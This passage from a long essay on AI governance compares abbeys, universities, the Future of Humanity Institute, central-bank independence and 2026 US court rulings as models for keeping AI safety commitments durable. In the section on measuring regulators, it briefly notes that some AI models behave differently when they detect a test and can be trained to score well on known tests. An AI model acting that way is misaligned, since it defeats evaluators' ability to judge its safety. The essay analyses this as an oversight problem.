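| It was still open in 2008 | 17% | – |
| It closed through mismanagement | 13% | 387 years |
| It lost control of its affairs, for example in a takeover | 7% | 313 years |
| It became a collegiate church, whose members could own property | 6% | 325 years |
| It closed voluntarily | 4% | 540 years |

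At most about a quarter of the abbeys therefore closed because of internal failure. The figures imply about 125 closures in roughly 69,000 combined years of operation, or a closure rate of 0.18% a year. At that rate, an abbey would have a 91% chance of lasting another 50 years.

However, the closures came in waves. Protestant rulers shut many abbeys during the Reformation, and in 1802 and 1803 Bavaria closed nearly all its remaining abbeys and took their property. Even a well-run abbey could be closed. Rost and colleagues concede that the abbeys' wealth may have turned politicians against them, and an archive that holds model weights worth billions of dollars could face the same risk.

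One explanation for the low rate of internal failure is the way Benedictines govern themselves. The monks elect their abbot and vote on important business. Every four or five years, monks from other abbeys visit to examine the accounts, interview the members and look for abuses of authority. A newcomer lives in the abbey for a few months, then spends a year on probation and three years under temporary vows before he can join for life, and the existing monks must approve him at each stage. Anthropic's trustees also choose their colleagues, but they have much less than four years to watch a candidate at work.

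These are plausible explanations, but the study has no comparison group. It left out Benedictine communities of women because their governance was different, but comparing them with the men's abbeys might have shown how much governance mattered. It also covers only houses that had become independent abbeys, so it may miss many that failed while they were small. The study still counted an abbey as a survivor after a century of luxury, although some of its monks had plainly stopped keeping their vows.

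Rost and colleagues regarded serious misconduct as negligible in modern abbeys, partly because the chief inspector of the Swiss Benedictines could not remember any. Two years later, it emerged that monks at Ettal, a Benedictine abbey in Bavaria, had beaten or sexually abused pupils at its school for decades. Inspectors from another abbey are independent of the abbot but share the order's interest in protecting its reputation. AI evaluators who hope to be invited back, or who all come from the same small profession, could overlook problems for similar reasons.

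### Do demanding rules help?

Monks give up marriage, property and much of their freedom, and these sacrifices may help explain why abbeys last. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested this idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Communes need their members to work for the common good, so they attract people who want to benefit without working. According to the costly signalling theory of religion, demanding rituals and taboos keep such people out, because few would give up alcohol or sex just to avoid work.

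Religious communes tend to outlive secular ones. In a study of 200 communes, Sosis found that 39% of the religious ones still existed after 20 years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. Sosis and Bressler later counted the restrictions that 83 communes placed on what members could eat, own, wear and do. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many restrictions as secular ones, and the religious communes that imposed more lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number of restrictions made no detectable difference to how long they lasted.

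Strict rules may not be what helped communes last, because historians know more about the rules of long-lived communes, and those communes had more time to invent rules. But if sacrifice does build loyalty in religious communes and not in secular ones, demanding sacrifices from the staff of an AI inspectorate probably won't make them loyal. One possible reason for the difference is that members of a secular group will ask whether a sacrifice is worth it, while believers may treat it as a sacred duty or expect a reward after death, which nobody can disprove.

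Newer evidence gives less support to the idea that religion helps communities survive. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. They found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after controlling for other differences. Communes were more likely to survive if they had more members, were older, or owned all their land. The study is larger and has better statistical controls than most earlier ones, but it covers only five years. It also leaves out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies (strict Protestant communities whose members share their property), where religion may matter most.

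Owning the land is the easiest of these advantages to copy. A steward that rents its building or stores model weights on a cloud company's computers can lose them because of someone else's business decision.

### Pope Leo and AI

Pope Leo XIV has made AI one of the main subjects of his papacy. He signed his first encyclical, on protecting the human person in the age of AI, on 15 May 2026. That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the treatment of industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The next day, Leo XIV set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican bodies, which take turns coordinating it (*Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, 2026).

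The Church has kept returning to one set of questions about work for longer than most companies have existed, with popes publishing new encyclicals for the 40th and 100th anniversaries of *Rerum Novarum*. It could do the same for AI by reminding people in 2066 what governments and companies promised in 2026. But an encyclical is mainly teaching, and a later pope can reinterpret it, as the history of *Vix Pervenit* shows.

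The Church would be poorly placed to enforce AI safety commitments. Excommunication would not deter a chief executive who isn't Catholic, and only about a sixth of the world's people are. The Holy See has no diplomatic relations with China, where several of the leading AI companies are based. It also has few people who could tell whether a company's test results were sound. In 2020 the Vatican persuaded Microsoft and IBM to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, but its principles, such as transparency and inclusion, are so broad that it would be difficult to prove that either company had broken them.

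The Church's moral authority can still be useful when both sides of a dispute accept it. Argentina and Chile, both overwhelmingly Catholic, nearly went to war over some islands in 1978 and then asked Pope John Paul II to mediate. His representatives worked with the two countries until they signed a treaty in 1984, which they have kept. An American company and a Chinese one would have much less reason to defer to a pope. Many people also object to the Church because it excludes women from the priesthood and for decades concealed the abuse of children. They might welcome its opinion on AI without accepting its right to make decisions.

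The Church's record suggests giving it a narrower and clearly defined duty that demands little of it. Cryptographers can split the key to an encrypted archive into five parts so that any three open the archive, but any two reveal nothing about the key. An abbey could keep one part on paper in a safe, which requires no knowledge of AI, and the instructions for releasing it could specify the exact circumstances and who must confirm them. The other four holders should be in different countries and outside the Church, so that neither a government that seized monasteries nor Church leaders in Rome could obtain enough parts to open the archive.

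## Universities

Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 institutions in the Western world that existed by 1520 and still had recognisable forms, similar functions and unbroken histories. Seventy of them were universities. The others included the Catholic Church, the parliaments of Britain, Iceland and the Isle of Man, and several Swiss cantons. Defenders of universities have quoted the list for decades, and it appears in later editions of Kerr's book *The Uses of the University*.

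Kerr's numbers are rough. His 70 universities surviving from 1520 are probably more than existed then, since Europe had about 57 functioning universities in 1500 and 73 in 1625. He must have defined "university" or "unbroken history" broadly. Revolutionary France abolished its universities in 1793, and 18 of the 35 German universities that existed in 1789 disappeared in the upheavals that followed. He also seems to have left out other surviving institutions, such as the Benedictine abbey of Einsiedeln, founded in 934, and the bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena, founded in 1472.

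Younger institutions have often failed. The historian Richard Hofstadter wrote that only one in five American colleges created before the Civil War survived. The later historian Colin Burke thought this estimate was much too low because it included colleges that had obtained a charter but never taught anyone.

Universities, like the Benedictine abbeys, are more useful evidence than the Church as a whole because people have founded hundreds of them, under many kinds of government, and a surprising number of the early ones still teach. Kerr's count supports the claim that they survived, but it does not show that any of them kept a particular promise.

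### Old colleges, new purposes

All Souls College in Oxford no longer performs the duty it is named after. Henry VI and the archbishop of Canterbury founded it in 1438, partly so that its fellows would pray for the dead, especially those who had died in the wars with France. The government banned such prayers during the Reformation, but the college kept its land and name and is now a wealthy centre of research.

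Oxford and Cambridge kept religious tests for more than two centuries. From 1581, students had to accept the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of belief, to enter Oxford. Cambridge admitted students who did not accept them but would not give them degrees. Parliament removed the tests for most bachelor's degrees in the 1850s, and for nearly all remaining degrees and posts outside divinity in 1871.

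Protestant churches founded most of the early colleges in America, often to train ministers. George Marsden argued in *The Soul of the American University* (1994) that liberal Protestants did much of the secularising themselves, because they believed that science and a broad, nonsectarian morality would serve Christian ends. James Burtchaell's *The Dying of the Light* (1998) follows 17 Catholic and Protestant colleges. It describes presidents who assured their churches that nothing essential had changed, while departments hired professors for their scholarship and paid less and less attention to their faith. In 1905 Andrew Carnegie endowed free pensions for professors, but only at colleges without denominational control, and some colleges cut their formal ties to a church to qualify.

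One reply is that these changes were deliberate reform rather than drift. Parliament debated the English religious tests for decades before it abolished them. Harvard made chapel attendance voluntary in 1886, under a president who openly wanted a modern university. The reformers also had a strong case, since the old rules had shut out Catholics, Jews and Protestant dissenters. Universities changed in other ways besides religion. Labaree (2021), in *Power of the Parochial in Shaping the American System of Higher Education*, notes that research became central to American colleges only in the late nineteenth century.

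The reply works well for England, where anyone can look up the statute and the date. It works less well for the American colleges. Their trustees took many of the individual steps openly, but few ever voted on whether the college should stop being Christian. An AI safety institute could lose its purpose in the same way if it always hired the most distinguished applicant and never asked whether that person cared about safety. After 30 years, it might do excellent computer science but little work on safety.

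### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford housed one of the first academic groups to study the dangers of advanced AI, the Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, but it lasted for 19 years. Its researchers helped to turn AI safety and AI governance into academic fields, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider audience.

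Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, lists where the money came from. These were some of the main sources:

| Years | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through an Oxford school he endowed | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school's programme on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
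| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

In its early years the institute had to take on less relevant research to pay its bills. By 2018 it had more money than it could spend, because the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, restricted hiring. Much of the second Open Philanthropy grant, the largest donation in the faculty's history, remained unspent. In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. The institute shrank steadily from a peak of about 40 staff, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

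Former staff blame the faculty's bureaucracy. By their count, it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a Covid forecasting project that a donor had offered money to expand. The project could not expand because the university found it too difficult to accept a grant that would pay outside software engineers.

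The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university said only that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Bostrom says officials told him that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the decision had nothing to do with a racist email he wrote in 1996, which came to light in January 2023. The university had suspended him over the email, then concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

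The best case for the faculty comes from people who worked at the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once ran its administration, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" on matters that had little to do with its intellectual independence. He had found that a monthly meeting with the faculty's head administrator solved most problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021, complaining in a letter that Bostrom delegated badly and neglected relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics".

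Both accounts are probably true. The institute had outgrown the faculty responsible for it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty valued papers in leading philosophy journals, but the institute wanted ideas that might change what governments and AI companies did. More tact might have kept the institute open for several more years, but the faculty would still have had no reason to want it.

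The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group in the same faculty as the older institute, closed in July 2025 after seven years. Its *History of GPI* gives no reason. Ough had noted its survival before then, which seemed to suggest that the older institute had brought about its own end, but the comparison now proves little either way.

### The lifespan of the host

Teaching at Oxford began by 1096, but the university's age is almost no evidence of how long an institute there will last. If a university has a 0.1% chance of closing each year, and an institute inside it has a 4% chance of closing each year while the university exists, then the university has a 95% chance of surviving 50 years and the institute has about a 12% chance. These rates are invented, and 4% may be too low for institutes that start with three years' funding.

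The Future of Humanity Institute controlled very little of what it needed to survive. The faculty decided whom it could hire and whether it could raise money, and from 2022 its staff could not update their website. They discussed moving to one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics department or leaving the university. None of these plans worked, partly because staff did not want to lose Oxford's name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020. Its AI governance team left the university in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation that continued after the institute closed.

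Some small parts of universities last. Cambridge has had a Lucasian Professor of Mathematics since 1663, and Isaac Newton and Stephen Hawking both held the post. The chair began with its own endowment and has a simple duty that one person can perform. An AI safety institute might copy this by starting with a few endowed posts whose terms the host university cannot change alone. The institute should also own its data and name, and have a written right to take them to another host.

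Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes a free-standing institute instead of a university centre, citing the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute as evidence that university centres are vulnerable to institutional politics. The institute would have about 14 resident scholars and an annual budget of $12 million. An irrevocable endowment would prevent the funder from influencing its research. At a real return of 3%, the endowment would need to be about $400 million, a modest sum for a founder of a leading AI company. But the institute would have no students or established reputation, and nobody yet knows whether it would be less likely to fail than a university centre.

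### Harvard and Columbia

A government can also put pressure on a host university. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, accusing it of failing to protect Jewish students. Columbia soon agreed to change some of its policies. In July it agreed to pay more than $220 million and accept an outside monitor for three years, and the government restored most of the money.

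That April, Harvard refused a broader set of demands, which included changes to its governance, hiring and admissions. The government then cut off its research grants. In September 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation and restored more than $2.6 billion. Casey and Thanawala (2026) report in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* that she saw little connection between the research and discrimination against Jews.

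The government appealed, and the court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. The government's lawyer argued that only a specialised claims court could decide the dispute because it was about contracts, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The three judges seemed sceptical but had apparently not ruled by early December. Meanwhile, the government was applying pressure in other ways. In July it opened an investigation into financial aid for Chinese students, as Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Files a Brief in Federal Funding Case* (2026) reports. It also sued Harvard for admissions data, but a judge dismissed that case for now because the government had skipped some required steps (Law360 reported the dismissal).

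Harvard's endowment, the largest of any university at more than $50 billion, helped it fight the federal government's demands. Federal grants also made up a smaller share of Harvard's revenue than of Columbia's. But the two universities had different leaders and faced different demands, so money may not fully explain their different responses. Harvard could not easily replace the grants, because donors had restricted much of its endowment to other purposes.

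A university that acted as an AI watchdog would have the same weakness. If its evaluators embarrassed a company that the government wanted to protect, officials could retaliate against cancer researchers who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Those researchers would have good reason to ask the university's president to close the AI programme.

### Money, computing power and staff

Universities also depend on the companies they would be watching. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The gap has almost certainly widened since, because training a leading model now costs far more than most universities could pay.

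Academics who lack their own computing power often need free credits from a cloud company or special access to a model, and the company can withdraw either. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found in 2021 that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. This does not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Professors may also choose questions their sponsors will pay to answer, which is harder to detect because reviewers cannot examine studies that were never done.

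Technology donors can also cut the funding they promised. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, planned to invest £10 billion over a decade in an Oxford research institute named after him. Cherwell's *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* reports that he reduced his plans after the institute's president clashed with him and left. An AI safety programme that relied on a similar promise could lose its staff if one donor changed his mind.

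### What a university could hold for AI

Universities are well suited to keeping records. In 1645 Charles I, who had made Oxford his wartime capital, asked to borrow a book from the university's Bodleian Library. The librarian refused because the founder's statutes forbade lending. The library also refused Oliver Cromwell nine years later. The rule was clear, and the university gave up little by keeping it. Oxford had already lost an earlier library. Royal commissioners removed most of its books in about 1550, and the university later sold the furniture.

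A university library could keep dated copies of every AI company's safety policies, along with test results and the documents that engineers would need to run old models. It would be a poor place to store the weights of a dangerous model, because universities have open networks and thousands of visitors. Libraries in several countries should hold the same records.

Universities can also measure the same thing for decades. Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography at the University of California, began measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958. The measurements stopped for a few months in 1964 for lack of money, but then resumed. His son took over after Keeling died in 2005. Wang and colleagues scored AI companies' White House commitments once, and researchers could score companies' promises every year by the same method. They would need to publish the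 method in advance and have enough guaranteed funding to continue after an unpopular result.

Training successors may be the most valuable thing a university can do, because its benefits last even if the programme closes. The Future of Humanity Institute's former researchers now work in governments, nonprofits and AI companies. Jan Leike, for example, went on to lead alignment work at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. This spreads knowledge of AI safety, but it also lets companies hire the people best able to criticise them.

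Universities cannot do much to enforce a commitment. A professor can show that a company has broken a commitment but cannot stop a release or demand to see a model. A university that respects academic freedom also cannot order its professors to keep investigating. Universities should therefore have a standing agreement to send their findings to a regulator that can act on them, and to publish them at the same time in case the regulator does nothing.

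## Central banks

A regulator that received a university's findings would still have to act on them, even when the government did not want it to. Governments have deliberately given central banks this kind of independence. A central bank controls a country's money supply and short-term interest rates, and in most rich countries ministers cannot tell it what rate to set. Economists have a precise theory of why a government would give up this control, and decades of data on what happened when governments did.

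### A promise nobody believes

Employers and workers usually agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and employers hire more people for a while. A government that promised stable prices therefore has a reason to break its promise once people have signed their contracts. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon built a simple model of it in 1983.

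Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected. The government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit of surprising people, with b measuring how much the government values a surprise. Suppose b is 4. Once people have agreed on wages, πᵉ is fixed. Each small increase in inflation then adds harm at a rate of π and benefit at a rate of 4, so the government keeps raising inflation until it reaches 4%.

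People can work this out as well, so they expect 4% from the start.

| Government's loss | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| It delivers 0% | 0 | 16 |
| It delivers 4% | −8 | 8 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the government's loss is 8 lower if it chooses 4% inflation rather than zero, so nobody believes a promise of zero. The government ends up with a loss of 8 and no extra output, whereas a promise it could not break would have given it a loss of zero. Keeping a promise that nobody believes has the worst result, because employers who have agreed to large pay rises then lay people off.

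Reputation can help make a promise of low inflation credible. Barro and Gordon supposed that people punish a breach by expecting high inflation for the following year. If the government weights next year's losses q times as much as this year's, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is b(1 − q)/(1 + q). With q at 0.9, that is about 0.2%. A minister who expects to lose the next election might have a q of 0.3, which raises the minimum to about 2.2%. This supports giving the job to people with long terms. It also gives us reason to doubt that reputation would restrain an AI company that thought one breach could put it permanently ahead of its rivals.

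### Appointing someone stricter

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and then not interfere. If the appointee weighs the harm from inflation k times as heavily as the public does, inflation will be b/k. If k is 2, inflation falls from 4% to 2%, and the public's loss falls from 8 to 2.

On these numbers the strictest possible appointee would be best, but Rogoff showed that this changes when the economy suffers shocks. Suppose a surprise is worth 6 in a bad year and 2 in a good one, both are equally likely, and people agree wages before they know which is coming. The public's average loss is then 10/k² − 4/k. This loss is 6 if the appointee shares the public's preferences, and it is lowest, at −0.4, when k is 5. With an appointee who cares only about inflation, the loss rises back to zero, because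 that person would never help in a recession. An AI regulator who cared only about avoiding risk would make a similar mistake by blocking models that could safely do a lot of good.

Rogoff's remedy also requires the government to know its appointee's views. Anthropic had a similar problem when it made Ben Bernanke a trustee, since outsiders know far more about his views on inflation than on AI risk.

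Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued in 1998 that the theory missed the point because real central bankers did not try to push output above a sustainable level, so there was little temptation to remove. Bennett McCallum made a more damaging objection in 1995, that appointing a strict central banker only moves the problem, because a government that wants surprise inflation can overrule or dismiss the banker. Rogoff's remedy therefore works only if dismissal is difficult.

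### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. Their index, published in 1992, runs from 0 to 1 and uses 16 features of each law, such as how the governor can lose the job, who decides policy, and how much the bank may lend to the government. Among rich countries, those with more independent banks had lower inflation. Among developing countries the law made no detectable difference, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often (Argentina had almost one new governor a year).

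Turnover is an imperfect measure too. Governors may lose their jobs because inflation is high, which would produce the same pattern, and a governor who does whatever the president wants may stay for decades.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment. This matches Barro and Gordon's model, in which the extra inflation does not raise output.

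But Germans had lived through the hyperinflation of 1923, and might have insisted on stable prices under any law. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a powerful financial industry, which loses money when inflation rises, explained both the independent central banks and the low inflation. New Zealand's inflation fell from about 16% in 1987 to 1% in 1992, but more than half of that fall came before the law making its central bank independent took effect.

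Newer studies follow many countries through their reforms, which removes the influence of anything about a country that stays constant. Carolina Garriga published an index for 182 countries in 2016. She and Cesar Rodriguez then found that legal independence also went with lower inflation across 118 developing countries, especially the more democratic ones. Davide Romelli's data cover 155 countries over the century to 2023 and include 370 reforms. These studies provide better evidence than the early comparisons, though a government may reform its central bank because it has already decided to fight inflation.

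Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors found in 2008 that laws making central banks independent had the most effect where politicians faced moderate constraints. Politicians ignored the new laws where constraints were weak. Turkey's president, for example, removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021 while pressing for lower interest rates. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

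A government can also pressure a central bank without dismissing anyone. Carola Binder used regular country reports by analysts to identify political pressure on 118 central banks since 2010. About 10% of them faced it in an average year, almost always to loosen policy, and the pressure was associated with higher inflation. Her figure must miss some pressure applied in private. Outsiders know how hard Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chair before the 1972 election largely because Nixon recorded their conversations.

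The evidence suggests that central bank independence probably lowers inflation where politicians generally obey the law. It gives much less reason to think that a well-drafted statute can protect a steward from a government that doesn't obey the law.

### The two banks before the Federal Reserve

The United States learned about time inconsistency early. Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless. It realised that it would have to "tie its own hands", as Chief Justice John Roberts put it in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), and gave the job of issuing money to a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders.

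Two national banks with similar independence followed. Congress let the first bank's 20-year charter expire in 1811, then chartered the second in 1816 when the country's finances had deteriorated. Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension in 1832, calling the bank a tool of the rich, and then easily won re-election. Both charters had an end date, so the banks' opponents only had to win once, at a time they knew in advance. Roberts blames the second bank's downfall on its independence, because Jackson would not accept a bank he could not control.

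After almost 80 years without a central bank and several financial panics, Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". One term ends every two years, so a president who served four years would fill only two seats if nobody left early, though governors often do. The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget, which prevents Congress from cutting off its funding.

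### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

President Trump spent much of 2025 demanding lower interest rates. On 20 August, a housing official he had appointed accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. She denies it. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and announced five days later that he had fired her. No president had tried to remove a governor before. At a cabinet meeting the next day, he said of the board, "We will have a majority very shortly", according to Real Estate News (2025).

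Cook sued, and on 9 September 2025, a week before the next vote on interest rates, a district judge ruled that she could stay while the case continued (Roll Call, *Judge keeps Cook at Fed as courts consider lawsuit on her firing*, 2025). The Supreme Court agreed on 29 June 2026 by five votes to four. If one justice in the majority had voted differently, she would have lost her seat at once.

The majority rejected the government's arguments that courts could not review a president's reasons at all and that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was enough for removal. It held that a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that a post on social media did not meet this requirement. It also set "a substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.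 Roberts wrote that without such a threshold, any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the alleged fraud, if true, would be sufficient cause to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook, and the ruling expressly left Trump free to try again. He did so within six weeks (Tucker and Wiseman, *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 7 August 2026). In October he set up a committee to investigate her, with a White House hearing planned for 5 November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", and one of them later said she had "no legal obligation" to attend the hearing (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*).

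Trump also used ordinary appointments to gain influence. Stephen Miran joined the board in September 2025 while on leave from his job as a White House economic adviser. Trump's nominee Kevin Warsh succeeded Jerome Powell as chair when Powell's term ended in May 2026. In January 2026, Powell had disclosed that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the Federal Reserve about his Senate testimony on a building renovation. He called the matter a pretext for pressure over interest rates.

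It is hard to tell whether any of this changed policy. The Federal Reserve cut rates three times in late 2025, by a total of 0.75 percentage points, but unemployment was rising and many economists wanted cuts anyway. Trump had asked for a rate of about 1%, and the Federal Reserve kept it above 3.5%. The protection for governors has worked so far, since Cook could keep voting for more than a year after Trump announced her dismissal. But she also needed lawyers, a sympathetic district judge and a willingness to face public scrutiny of her mortgages, and the next governor in her position may prefer to resign.

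### An exception for money

On the day it protected Cook, the Supreme Court removed the same protection from the heads of most other independent agencies. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because she did not fit his priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that he could. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit such dismissals (Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* gives a full account).

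The majority argued, partly on grounds of legitimacy, that officials who enforce the law use the president's power and so should answer to the president, who answers to the voters. The three dissenting justices replied that Congress had limited removals for 140 years. Sherman (2026) explains in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* that the decision's logic extends to the agencies that oversee labour relations and product safety. It probably also extends to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is perhaps the closest existing model for an AI regulator. Trump had already fired one of its members in June 2025.

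It is unclear whether Congress could still create an AI regulator whose head the president could not dismiss. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far to the president's power to dismiss regulators at will. The Supreme Court left room for exceptions covering other functions that people outside the executive branch have traditionally performed, but it may look for examples from the country's first decades. The bank that Congress chartered in 1791 provides one for central banking, while AI has no such precedent.

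Congress also could not safely shelter an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve. In a footnote to the Cook ruling, the justices warned that they were not endorsing new powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked whether even the Federal Reserve's existing powers over banks were all close enough to monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) lists this among the questions the majority did not answer.

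All 27 members of the European Union would have to agree to change the treaty that makes the European Central Bank independent. That makes the treaty much harder to change than the American statute, which Congress could repeal at any time with the president's signature.

### When should unelected officials have power?

Some people would object that a regulator no president could dismiss is undemocratic. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, took that objection seriously in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argued that legislators should insulate officials from politics only under certain conditions, which monetary policy meets fairly well.

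| Tucker's condition | Monetary policy | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can monitor whether officials meet the goal | Yes, often a 2% inflation target | No agreed measure |
| The public's preferences are reasonably settled | Mostly | Many people are worried, but they disagree about what to give up |
| Politicians would struggle to keep the promise themselves | Yes | Yes |
| The tools are likely to work | Usually | Tests and safeguards are unreliable |
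| Officials need not make major choices about values, or about who gains and loses | Disputed | Very hard to avoid |

Even central banks have trouble meeting the last condition. After 2008 several of them bought huge quantities of bonds, which raised the price of assets that mostly belonged to the rich. Tucker would keep such choices with elected politicians where possible. He also wants legislators to set the purpose and limits of the power, officials to publish the principles they will follow, and everyone to know in advance who takes over in an emergency.

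An AI regulator would plainly meet only the third condition. That is an argument against giving it the broad discretion of a central bank, though not against having a regulator. Congress could decide how much risk is acceptable and whether to halt a line of research, and leave the regulator to judge whether a particular model meets the standard. In Britain, the government similarly sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate.

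### A regulator without an inflation rate

Official statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, using prices that shops have little reason to hide. When American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, it was clear that the Federal Reserve had made a mistake, and it raised interest rates quickly. AI safety has no comparable measure, because a company can train its models to do well on a known test, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

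Counting disasters would not work either. A country with a 2% chance of a major AI disaster each year would still have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. If good regulation cut the annual risk to 0.2%, that chance would rise to 98%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the regulator was doing well, and politicians might take them as evidence that it was unnecessary.

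A workable substitute would be to measure what companies do. The measures could include whether outside evaluators received the final version of a model at least 60 days before its release, whether hired attackers stole a dummy file from the servers that hold the weights, and how many serious incidents the company reported late. Newspapers could print the results every quarter, and a regulator that ignored a bad result would have to explain itself. The evaluators should also keep some tests secret and replace them often, so that companies could not prepare for them.

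Different organisations should do the measuring and the regulating, as they do for inflation. But separation offers only limited protection. In August 2025, after a weak jobs report, Trump fired the head of the agency that compiles American inflation and employment figures. Several evaluators in different countries using the same published method would be harder to silence.

A company could pass every such check and still release a dangerous model, because measures of conduct can show whether it kept a promise about testing but not whether the testing was good enough.

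A deeper difference from central banking is that a government would have much less to gain from binding itself alone on AI. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government gains by binding itself even if no other government does, because its own people stop expecting inflation. A country that binds its AI companies may lose business or military advantages to one that does not, though its voters would get some benefits, such as fewer accidents.

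### The American bills of 2026

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

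Any of these would give the government powers over AI companies that no trust or university has, but the regulator would be far less independent than the Federal Reserve. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and the president can fire its secretary at will. In Rogoff's terms, the regulator would be as strict as the president of the day wanted. After the Slaughter ruling, a separate commission whose members serve long terms would probably not be much safer from presidential control.

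Congress could instead put more of the commitment into the law itself. A statute could forbid the release of a model until outside evaluators had published their results, and a new head of the regulator could not waive that requirement. It could also require the regulator to publish every evaluation within a fixed time. A president could still appoint someone willing to approve a model despite a bad result, but the public would know about the result.

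A state such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could also give the head of its own AI regulator a long fixed term. The Slaughter ruling concerns the president's control of federal officials, and all three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force. But Congress could later override the state's law, and the companies would have good reason to ask it to.

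## Constitutional courts

Congress could repeal any protection it gave an AI regulator, or override one that a state gave, but it could not do either to a clause of the US Constitution, which has never been amended without the agreement of three quarters of the states. A government that wanted an AI safety commitment to last after it lost its majority might therefore write the commitment into the constitution and rely on judges to enforce it.

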